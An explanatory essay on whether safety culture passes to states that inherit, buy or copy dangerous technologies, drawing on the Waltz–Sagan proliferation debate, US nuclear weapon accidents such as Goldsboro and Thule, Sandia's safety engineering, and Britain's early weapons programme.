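# Does safety culture transfer to organisations that acquire or copy dangerous technologies?

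## What safety culture is and how a technology changes hands

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that lead an organisation to give safety the attention it warrants. The term comes from nuclear power, and people now use it for any hazardous technology, from chemical plants to nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. Such technologies seldom stay with the state or firm that first developed them. Other states and firms inherit, buy or copy them. An acquirer may get working hardware without the habits that prevented disasters under the first developer, if the first developer had such habits.

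Outsiders can observe safety hardware, incident reporting and independent oversight more easily than habits. Incident reporting means recording accidents and near-accidents and sharing the records so that others can learn from them. A near-accident is an event that could have led to a serious accident but that a safeguard, a person or luck stopped. Independent oversight is review by a body that can stop or change an operation and does not answer to those who run it. An organisation that acquires a technology may get any one of these elements of safety without the others.

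### A term from Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" entered official use in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its meaning stayed open to interpretation for some years. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

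Half of safety culture is structure. Management sets a policy that safety comes before production schedules, assigns responsibilities clearly, and pays for enough trained staff that nobody has to rush. The state passes laws and gives a regulator the money, powers and freedom to enforce them. Large operators also have an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior managers. This unit is useful but not strictly independent, because it ultimately answers to the people who run the plant.

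The other half is how individuals respond to that structure. The group insisted that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically, and it wanted alertness, judgement and a questioning attitude. It also expected every operator to reply "But this is what we do already", so it appended a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, a website, relays similar advice from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who suggests looking for places where people's behaviour differs from what the organisation professes and then finding out why. Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, says that culture often affects behaviour "unconsciously". If she is right, transfer is difficult from the start, because people cannot write down or sell habits they are unaware of.

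Chernobyl illustrates why it is useful to distinguish between hardware, written rules and culture. The operators put their reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident. Yet according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's review of the lessons, they broke no operating policy on several vital points because no policy existed. Nobody had made the operating organisation aware of how important it was to keep a minimum operating reactivity margin (roughly, a reserve of control rods in the core), or how hazardous this type of reactor became at low power. Better written rules would have helped, as would designers who passed on what they knew and operators who were in the habit of stopping to ask questions.

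Safety culture has a weakness as an explanation, because almost anyone can find signs of a bad culture after an accident, while a plant that has not yet had an accident gets the benefit of the doubt. Showing that a culture failed to transfer therefore requires evidence other than the accident itself, such as a missing interlock, a report that nobody filed, or a regulator without the power to close the plant.

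### Inheriting, buying and copying

An acquirer that inherits a technology takes over a working operation, including the objects, the files, usually the staff, and sometimes the ministry or department above them. In principle, all of these can transfer at once, but the money and political order that kept the operation running may not come with them.

A buyer gets equipment and manuals, can pay for training, and may have the vendor's engineers on site for years. But it cannot import a regulator with the power to shut the plant, because that power depends on the buyer's own laws. It can hire foreign inspectors and copy foreign statutes, but its own government still has to let the inspectors act.

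An organisation that copies a technology works from published papers, stolen documents or a specimen it takes apart. The original developer often doesn't want the technology copied, and then has no reason to explain why a given part or procedure is there. Copying therefore passes on less besides the object itself than any other kind of transfer. The copying organisation can reproduce a safety device without understanding it, or leave one out because it seems to do nothing.

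In practice the routes overlap. The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), points out that Britain and the Soviet Union both drew on Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project who spied for Moscow. Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only the documents he passed on. Even with the plans, Soviet engineers had to build an entire nuclear industry and work out American practices for themselves, which took four years, slightly longer than the American project. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis finds that this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

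The documents lacked tacit knowledge, which is know-how that cannot be fully written down and passes between people who work together. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that this knowledge matters so much to weapon design that a state which let its designers die out would later have to reinvent the bomb more than copy it.

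*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives a plain example from Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran had the materials and plenty of information, but many of its centrifuges went out of balance and, in the words of the head of its atomic agency, "turned to powder". The engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands. A little sweat is enough to wreck a rotor that spins at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The technicians needed fabric gloves, and learning this took a number of broken centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

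Trial and error can replace lost know-how about production fairly quickly, though it ruins some parts along the way. Without the glove, the centrifuges broke at once and kept breaking until someone found the cause. Trial and error works much less well for know-how about rare accidents, because errors are few and the first serious one may be the disaster. A crew that skips a safety check on a warhead will most likely see nothing happen for years.

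Two findings qualify this picture. Dennis notes that equipment can replace tacit knowledge over time. Copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Safety that engineers have built into a device should likewise transfer better than safety that depends on its users, so long as the new users maintain the device and leave it switched on. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states hardly ever recruit foreigners for significant work, but that many send their first generation of scientists abroad to learn. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. However, most of what South Africans studied abroad was peaceful nuclear technology, so any habits they brought home were those of a civilian laboratory, and they had not been taught how to look after a warhead.

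### Four terms for weapon safety

A plutonium implosion bomb has a core of nuclear material inside a shell of high explosive, which must detonate on all sides at once to compress the core. A fire, a crash or a bullet is more likely to set the explosive off at one point. The one-point safety standard requires that a detonation starting at a single point not produce a significant nuclear yield. The US Department of Defense requires that, in such a detonation, the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. For a weapon that has not received its arming signals, the department also limits the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's life in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each credible accident.

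A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An environmental sensing device (ESD) guards against arming in the wrong circumstances, such as a truck fire, by blocking it until the weapon has experienced the conditions of a real delivery. These conditions include a period of free fall, a particular acceleration curve, and changes in temperature and pressure, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website.

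De-mated weapons are warheads that a state stores apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. Separate storage is a practice, so a state can easily adopt it without technical drawings from another country, and can just as easily abandon it in a crisis.

### Waltz: newcomers have reason to be careful

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow spread of the bomb would do more good than harm, because it makes war too dangerous to start. This requires nuclear forces that are not prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz thought new nuclear states would meet this condition. They have "every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, since a warhead that struck another country by accident would invite retaliation.

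He also argued from history that every nuclear state passes through a period of crude forces, and that all of them had so far kept control of their weapons, even when relations among Washington, Moscow and Beijing were at their bitterest. He saw no reason why newcomers should find it harder, since a state that builds a bomb must already have a highly trained group of scientists and engineers, and a state that buys one will have to hire technicians to maintain and control it.

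Domestic instability did not worry Waltz much. He argued that unstable governments are the least likely to start weapon programmes, because the programmes are expensive and take a long time to produce results. If a nuclear state did fall into civil strife, he doubted that the factions would have anyone to aim the weapons at. He also complained that many Westerners who fear nuclear weapons in poorer countries rely on old imperial attitudes instead of evidence.

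The incentive he describes is limited, because a country risks retaliation only if its warhead lands on somebody else. A fire that scatters plutonium over the owner's own airfield provokes no retaliation, so the government's care to prevent one has to come from concern for its own people and forces. A president's fear of catastrophe can affect how a sergeant handles a warhead only through an organisation, which has its own routines and its own reasons to keep quiet.

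Waltz's argument also doesn't depend on safety culture being transferred, because he holds that an acquirer is careful out of fear of the consequences, whether or not the first developer taught it anything. An acquirer's care alone is therefore poor evidence of transfer.

### Sagan: organisations get in the way

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, focuses on how organisations behave. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a book of debate with Waltz, he argues that Waltz confuses what rational states should do with what real states will do. In Sagan's account, large organisations run on routines, settle for the first acceptable option, fix on narrow measures of success, and tend to learn only after something has failed.

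He combines this with normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents despite precautions. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily follow. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A large nuclear arsenal is both complex and tightly coupled. It needs many interlocking parts, and its designers couple them tightly on purpose so that the country can retaliate promptly under attack.

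Sagan himself adds that politics within an organisation affects its safety. Some leaders put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. After an accident, senior officers have good reason to blame the operator, because doing so clears them and usually costs less than changing the procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. If organisations generally behave this way, incident reporting will be the hardest safety practice to transfer, because it depends on people trusting their superiors.

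High-reliability theorists disagree. They hold that a well-run organisation can manage hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Sagan, who opposes them, reduces their case to three strategies. The organisation builds in redundancy so that a backup catches each failure, learns by trial and error, and instils a "culture of reliability" through training, shared values and discipline. On this view, safety comes from good management, which a newcomer could in principle learn.

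He doubts all three strategies. Backups make a system more complex and opaque, and can fail together from a common cause. In one of the American near-accidents he describes, a safety measure kept a bomber with thermonuclear weapons circling over a radar base in Greenland. Blame interferes with learning. Strong socialisation can lead to contempt for outsiders, excessive concern for reputation, and cover-ups. These objections show that each strategy can backfire but not how often, which is largely what the two schools disagree about. Until something goes wrong, an organisation with a real culture of reliability may look much the same as one with merely a proud culture.

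### Five reasons why newcomers may do worse

So far the argument applies to old and new nuclear states alike. Sagan gives five further reasons to expect more danger from newcomers.

Sagan argues that poor states can spend less on safety devices, so their weapons will be cruder and stay crude for longer. He cites the Iraqi bomb design that United Nations inspectors examined after the 1991 Gulf War. It had so much weapon-grade uranium in the core that the bomb would always have been close to going off. One inspector said that a rifle bullet could set it off, and that he would not want to be near if it fell off a desk. No state that meant to meet a one-point safety standard would build such a bomb. Waltz also expects new nuclear states to start with crude weapons, but he and Sagan disagree about how long that stage lasts. The Iraqi case doesn't show who is right, because war cut the programme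 short while the bomb was still a design.

Sagan's next reason is secrecy. A hidden programme keeps its staff in separate compartments, so nobody reviews safety as a whole, and no public debate challenges the bureaucrats and officers in charge. It also has to do without full-scale nuclear tests, which designers use to develop safety features. South African engineers who examined their country's untested first device judged it "an unqualified design" that could not meet the specifications for safety, security and reliability then under development. The case supports Sagan's view that secrecy makes weapons less safe. But the engineers, working in a secret programme far from any first developer, were also drawing up strict specifications and holding their own work to them, much as Waltz would predict.

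Warning time also differs. At the start of the cold war, the superpowers had many hours to decide whether a warning was real. That fell to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and to less than ten in the 1970s, when missile submarines began patrolling off their coasts. India and Pakistan share a border, as do North and South Korea, so they start with almost no time to decide, and their sensors are probably poorer.

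When warning time is short, a leader who fears that a first strike will kill him may delegate launch authority, letting lower commanders fire on their own judgement. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers of his Special Security Organization authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were to launch at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington to ask whether it was nuclear. An Iraqi officer with launch authority might have wondered the same. The case involves no nuclear weapons, so it supports the argument only by analogy, though a close one.

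Sagan turns last to domestic unrest. Waltz had asked whom the factions would aim at, and Sagan answers that unrest could cause an accident even if they aimed at no one. A firefight at a weapons base, sabotage by unpaid staff or a hurried convoy could each cause one. At Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant in 1992, a programmer reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety. Sagan also cites a rushed weapon test in Algeria in 1961 and China's launch of a missile with a live warhead in 1966.

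Some of these reasons are not about culture. Short warning time results from geography and poverty limits budgets, and good safety habits would not remove either problem. An accident with either cause would support Sagan's argument about proliferation without showing that safety culture had failed to transfer.

### What evidence would favour each side

By 2003 no new nuclear state had suffered a catastrophic weapons accident. Sagan called this probably "the lull before the storm", since many of these states had not yet deployed assembled weapons. Waltz could take the same record as confirmation of his view. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, doubts that the record alone will settle the matter, short of several nuclear wars, because each side interprets the same events differently. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) remarks that Sagan has to be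 right only once and Waltz every time. That is a sound reason for caution in policy, but it is less useful as a test of the theories, since a single disaster in many decades would be compatible with organisations that are mostly careful.

Smaller events are better evidence for deciding between Waltz and Sagan. Evidence for Waltz would be that acquirers adopted safeguards early, before any accident forced them to and even though the safeguards reduced readiness, and that they replaced crude designs with safe ones within a few years. Evidence for Sagan would be near-accidents that left procedures unchanged, operators who hid them, and safety improvements that came only when outsiders imposed them. Testing whether safety culture itself transfers requires a comparison that neither man set out to make. If it does transfer, acquirers that received trained people and working institutions should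 do better on safety than those that received only objects and documents, at similar levels of wealth and threat.

A state that publishes no near-accidents may have had none, or may have no one willing to report them, while a long public list can be a sign of a healthy safety culture. The most extensive evidence therefore comes from the United States, which Sagan treats as a hard case for his own theory because its military is professional and under strong civilian control. He reasoned that if serious safety problems turned up there, they would probably be worse elsewhere. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because the United States also kept a very large arsenal at high readiness and so had far more occasions for something to go wrong.

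## The United States and the first developer's own record

The earliest American atomic bombs could hardly cause a nuclear explosion by accident, because crews kept the capsule of fissile material in a separate container until someone inserted it, often in the bomb bay during flight. On five occasions in 1950 alone, American bombers crashed with a bomb aboard or jettisoned one, and none of those accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion.

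That protection disappeared in the late 1950s, when designers moved to the "sealed pit", which had the nuclear material built into the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were ready at once, which mattered to commanders who feared a surprise attack. They also made missile warheads possible, since nobody can insert a capsule in flight. Safety now depended on switches that kept electricity away from the firing circuit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government files declassified.

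Others in government produced more worrying figures, as the engineer Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. In one early study, Defense Department analysts assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. They proposed limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study estimated that if the weapons were loaded onto aircraft, the chance of an accidental explosion within ten years would be one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb.

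In 1957 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, reviewed all the accidents up to then. Two years later it worked with the laboratories that design the nuclear parts on a report about the dangers of sealed-pit weapons. So some engineers were studying the problem before it had caused a famous scare, much as Waltz would expect.

### The Goldsboro crash

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. It was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that describes one bomb's fall to the ground.

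| Step towards detonation | Normal cause | What happened to the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arming pin comes out | The crew pulls a lanyard from the cockpit | The twisting weapons bay pulled the pin, which armed an electrical generator |
| Generator supplies power | A cable pulls free as the bomb leaves the aircraft | The cable pulled free |
| Pressure switches close | The bomb falls to the right altitude | The switches closed |
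| Parachute opens and timer runs | The bomb clears the aircraft | Both worked |
| Batteries start | The earlier steps are complete | The batteries started |
| Crush switch sends the firing signal | The bomb hits the ground | The switch sent the signal |
| Arm/safe switch lets the signal through | The crew sets the switch from the cockpit | The switch stayed at "safe" and the bomb did not detonate |

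A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through nearly the same conditions as one released deliberately, so most of the safeguards failed one after another. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, re-examined the 1961 crash in 1969. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, the aircraft's break-up defeated two, and the fourth was the arm/safe switch.

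Engineers in an internal Sandia film acknowledge that the bomb could be said to have worked as designed, since it had several safeguards in case some failed, and one held. They add that this kind of switch had operated inadvertently in some 30 other incidents. The switch ran on an ordinary 28-volt signal, which a loose wire could supply, and Jones noted several cases in which aircraft had flown with it on because of a short circuit or human error.

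The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart on the ground. According to the 1987 review, its high explosive detonated, but two later Sandia papers, Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012) and Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998), say there was no explosion. The impact left this bomb's switch in the "armed" setting, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*. This bomb had not gone through the full firing sequence, whereas the first bomb had, with its switch at "safe".

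News of the crash did reach senior officials. Sandia had written two detailed reports by the end of February, and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, was badly frightened when he heard about it. In January 1963 he told a meeting of defence and State Department officials that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". He also said the government was spending millions of dollars to reduce the risk of an accidental launch, and doubted that the Soviet Union was spending as much.

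The practical response was slower. In October 1961 a Sandia report recommended coded controls, the idea behind permissive action links, and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. But according to the National Security Archive (2022), worry about deliberate misuse was a large part of the reason for the report, because allied troops were about to train on American weapons. The airborne alert continued for another seven years (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

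### What commanders did and did not hear

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan describes three American near-accidents from that month. In one, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch if it knew about the other nine missiles. SAC presumably saw nothing to report, since the test went ahead as planned.

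Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately, without waiting for anyone else. This seriously violated the safety rules, and an investigation followed after the crisis. Someone altered the evidence, so higher authorities did not learn that the officers had made an unauthorised launch possible.

On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack, and the officers in the control room took it for a real one. They discovered the mistake only when there was no explosion in Tampa.

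Sagan finds that the commands changed none of the relevant procedures afterwards, and that they repeated the same kinds of risky operation during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973. Malmstrom is the most troubling case, because someone there deliberately deceived investigators. The other two could have happened in an honest organisation that had not thought far enough ahead. All three happened during a crisis, when forces were at unusually high readiness, so they are better evidence of how the system worked under strain than of how it normally worked.

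In another of Sagan's cases, SAC kept a B-52 circling for years above Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether the radar there had been attacked. The radar was meant to detect Soviet missiles, and if its communications went dead, SAC would not know whether a link had failed or an attack had begun. NORAD installed sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion, but SAC wanted confirmation under its own control. The bomber was part of the airborne alert, so it carried thermonuclear weapons. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC imagined that it might crash and one of its weapons detonate, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

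On 21 January 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed on the sea ice near Thule. Fire destroyed the weapons and contaminated the area, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert the next day, but Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed B-52s over the Thule radar in future crises.

Goldsboro came closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule, as far as the published evidence shows, but Thule led to the bigger change. Thule was the second accident in two years to scatter radioactive material over an ally's territory. In January 1966 a bomber had collided with its tanker above Palomares, Spain, and the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. By 1968 the country also had far more missiles in silos and submarines than in 1961, so giving up the flights would weaken its deterrent less. The effects of embarrassment and reduced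 need are hard to separate.

The armed forces did have an incident reporting system. In the 1960s, the Defense Atomic Support Agency used a restricted letter, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2023), now online, to inform commanders about events that the services, contractors and civilian bodies had reported. The agency planned to add new events every quarter. The system's weakness was that it depended on units being willing to submit reports.

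An accident in December 1964 shows outside experts providing expertise that the Air Force lacked. Repeatedly removing and reinserting a fuse set off a small rocket on a Minuteman missile near Vale, South Dakota. The 1.2-megaton warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The Air Force asked the laboratories for help but was ready to move the warhead without them. A laboratory official advised it to wait for people who knew the design, because engineers feared that static electricity could trigger a detonation. The crew eventually lifted the warhead out in a nylon cargo net. Sandia's report recommended that in future the laboratories respond "whether requested or not".

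The public learned much less. The Defense Department's first list of nuclear weapon accidents, in 1968, had 17 entries, growing to 27 by 1977 and 32 by 1980, according to Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*. The department's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* differs slightly, describing 26 summaries released in 1977 and another written after an accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman there dropped a wrench socket into a silo and punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile, which exploded hours later and killed one person. The explosion prompted the department to compile the longer list, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

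Maggelet and Oskins note that even the longer list leaves out four accidents during Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in 1962, although the department had told the press about at least two of them at the time. The list also excludes lesser events. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. A foreign government that wanted to learn from American accidents therefore had no official public list before 1968, and only brief summaries afterwards.

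### How Sandia's engineers won the argument

A device that stops a bomb from going off by accident might also stop it from working in wartime. When Sandia proposed environmental sensing devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable. It didn't help that Sandia's managers called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel.

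On 14 March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits that the Defense Department still applies, in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. Until then, agencies' risk figures could not be compared, because a stated probability might cover one weapon or all of them, over a year or a weapon's lifetime.

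Some agencies also counted the rarity of accidents in a weapon's favour. If *p* is the chance of an accident and *q* is the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion, the overall risk is *p* × *q*. A weapon with a high *q* can therefore look safe as long as accidents are rare. Walske limited *q* to one in a million, so designers had to assume that a crash or fire had already happened. The limit applied until the weapon received its "pre-arm" signal, which for a missile warhead was the acceleration of launch.

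Weapons still had to be checked against the limit. In the same year Jack Howard, an executive vice-president at Sandia, set up an independent safety group, and a supervisor named Stan Spray led a study of weapons in fires, crashes and other abnormal conditions. There had been too few accidents for meaningful statistics, and there were too many possible kinds to plan for each, so the group began damaging components to see how they behaved.

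Earlier designers had assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis and were grossly misleading. In practice, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group collected the ruined parts in a "burned board room" and showed them to Sandia's managers and visitors from the Pentagon.

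The engineers responded by building a few parts whose behaviour in an accident they could predict. They enclosed the parts essential for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Energy can pass only through a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that opens the path when it receives a particular sequence of pulses, often 24. A loose wire or lightning strike is unlikely to produce the sequence, and the weapon does not contain it until the crew deliberately arms the weapon. Most strong links lock after one wrong input. At Goldsboro, by contrast, an ordinary direct current could have moved the last switch.

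Because no barrier survives every fire, the weapon also has a weak link, a part that it needs to detonate and that fails early. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, which is made from materials with a low melting point. In a fuel fire, the capacitor should be useless before the strong link or the barrier fails. This works best when the two links sit close together and heat up at the same rate. In the first generation they were not always close, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a hot spot could have damaged the strong link first.

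Designers also use two strong links in series. If each fails in no more than one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

or Walske's one in a million. Proving that figure for a single switch would require tens or hundreds of thousands of test specimens, far more than anyone would build for the weapons themselves. But the multiplication is valid only if no common cause defeats both switches. The break-up at Goldsboro was exactly such a cause. Sandia therefore uses different mechanisms for the two links, though lack of space sometimes prevents full independence.

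Getting the safety improvements accepted took much longer than engineering them. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, signed a letter stating that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. William Stevens, a Sandia safety official who later wrote a history of the work, recalled that some defence officials were so angry at a display of the burned parts that "their comments defied reason". They took it as an attack on their management of the stockpile.

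Sandia National Laboratories identifies the B61-5 bomb of 1977 as the first weapon with the complete design. By 1990, Weaver reports, only half the stockpile had it, because the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for modifying old weapons and preferred to wait for new ones. In 1998 the oldest American weapons, in service for about 30 years, still had no strong links of this kind because their firing systems had no room for them.

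These dates limit what anyone could have inherited or copied. Britain, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons well before 1968. They could have learned from American one-point safety work or the new coded locks, if the United States had shared them, but the mature system of strong and weak links did not yet exist. Its absence from an early acquirer's weapons was therefore not a failure of transfer.

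### Pressure from Congress

According to an Energy Department panel, attention to safety had "waned" by the 1980s. One worry was the W69, the warhead of a short-range attack missile that B-52s carried while on ground alert. Senior officials in the Pentagon and the Energy Department avoided questions about it, but this became harder when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the heads of the weapon laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story. The government first took the missiles off alert bombers temporarily, and by the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading them on alert B-52s in peacetime.

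Congress also wanted an independent review, which the physicist Sidney Drell chaired. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) concluded that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade after learning of them. During the cold war the United States had put explosive yield and missile range first. Its policy since 1984 had been maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", and many older weapons fell short of then-current standards because the services had expected to replace them.

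Newer designs had problems too. The W88 warhead, then entering production for Trident submarines, did not use insensitive high explosive, a type much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash. The warheads also sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The panel asked for a review of whether to redesign the missile while production was interrupted. It also wanted "Red Teams" to challenge every design and procedure, and to take unresolved disputes directly to the two responsible cabinet secretaries. It proposed an advisory committee like one Britain already had, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*.

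Some specialists were less worried. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the nuclear safety record "perfect" in his report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. He was right that no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear yield, but that standard counts the near miss with the first bomb at Goldsboro as a success. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, later found that retiring weapons had resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns. If so, much of the improvement in safety came from the end of the cold war, which made old weapons unnecessary.

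Congress and the press could force a decision in 1990 only because engineers had spent two decades documenting the problem. At least after 1968, Sandia had the questioning attitude that the IAEA's advisers later described, and it kept a safety group that was funded and managed separately from the designers. Its assessments list where each weapon departs from the safety principles, but don't declare the weapon acceptable. SAC and parts of the Pentagon had other priorities, however, and for years Sandia could warn them but not make them act. What an acquirer learned about safety would therefore have depended a good deal on which Americans it dealt with.

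Independent oversight sometimes worked without a scandal. During a review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile, experts found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields and launch the missile without authorisation. The Navy offered changes that Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, considered inadequate. Walske agreed, and the Navy had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars. Shay's objection succeeded because Walske, a senior Pentagon official, supported him, whereas Sandia had no such support in 1974.

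### After the cold war

The laboratories lost knowledge after they stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. When work on the refurbished W76-1 warhead began in the mid-2000s, many experienced people had left. According to Weaver, the new engineers had to work out why their predecessors had made particular choices, though they had the old records and worked in the same institutions. The programme still produced modern hardware, and Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a plant in Kansas City had built 1,000 strong links for the warhead by 2013. But if the first developer could lose this knowledge in a break of about ten years, a foreign team with only the drawings would have found it even harder to understand the design choices.

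The Air Force has also mishandled nuclear weapons. In 2007 it mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The warheads left Minot unnoticed and sat unguarded at Barksdale for hours. The error eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership. A year later, a maintenance crew at another base entered a Minuteman III silo to check a faulty sensor and found that a fire had burned the missile's cables five days earlier without anyone knowing.

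In 1990 the Drell panel criticised the weapons but praised the services for their "extreme care and high professionalism" in looking after them. That care later failed at Minot. Strong links make a detonation less likely if an aircraft crashes, but they do not stop a crew from loading the wrong missiles. Two incidents are too few to show that handling had become worse across the force, but they do show that careful handling was still necessary even with better hardware.

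## Britain, which built with American help

Britain had better access to American knowledge than any other country that built nuclear weapons after the United States, though not at first. British scientists worked on the wartime bomb project, but soon after the war Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off almost all help. Britain went ahead alone and tested its first bomb in October 1952, less than six years after deciding to build one. The hurry made the work less safe, according to Peter Burt's *Playing with Fire* (2017), a study for the Nuclear Information Service, a British group that wants nuclear weapons abolished. Between 1955 and 1986 seven workers died in accidents at Aldermaston, where the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment designed the warheads. Two of them died in February 1959, when high explosive went off as they unloaded it from a trolley.

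The worst accident came in October 1957, when a reactor at Windscale that was making material for British bombs caught fire. In *The history of accidents in the UK's nuclear weapons programme* (2018), Cullen and Burt cite an estimate that the release caused about 100 deaths from cancer. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was about to visit Washington to win back American cooperation, and he worried in his diary that publishing the official inquiry's report "to the world, especially the Americans" might lose him the approval of Congress. He had all copies recalled and published a gentler White Paper instead. The hope of getting American technology had given Britain a reason to withhold the full report from the people best placed to learn from the accident or advise on it.

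### What the 1958 agreement allowed

In 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. Britain could also obtain American nuclear material for its weapons and test its own designs in Nevada. An early result was Red Snow, a British version of the American W28 hydrogen-bomb warhead. British engineers adapted the American drawings to their own manufacturing practice and built the warhead in Britain.

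Britain turned down some of what the Americans offered. In October 1960 a group of British specialists visited the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico. According to Walker's *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2019), they wanted a "lay-down" bomb, which a low-flying aircraft can drop and which survives hitting the ground before it explodes. They considered buying the American TX-57 without its warhead, but rejected it because it had little room for development and did not suit British aircraft. Britain designed its own bomb, the WE.177, instead.

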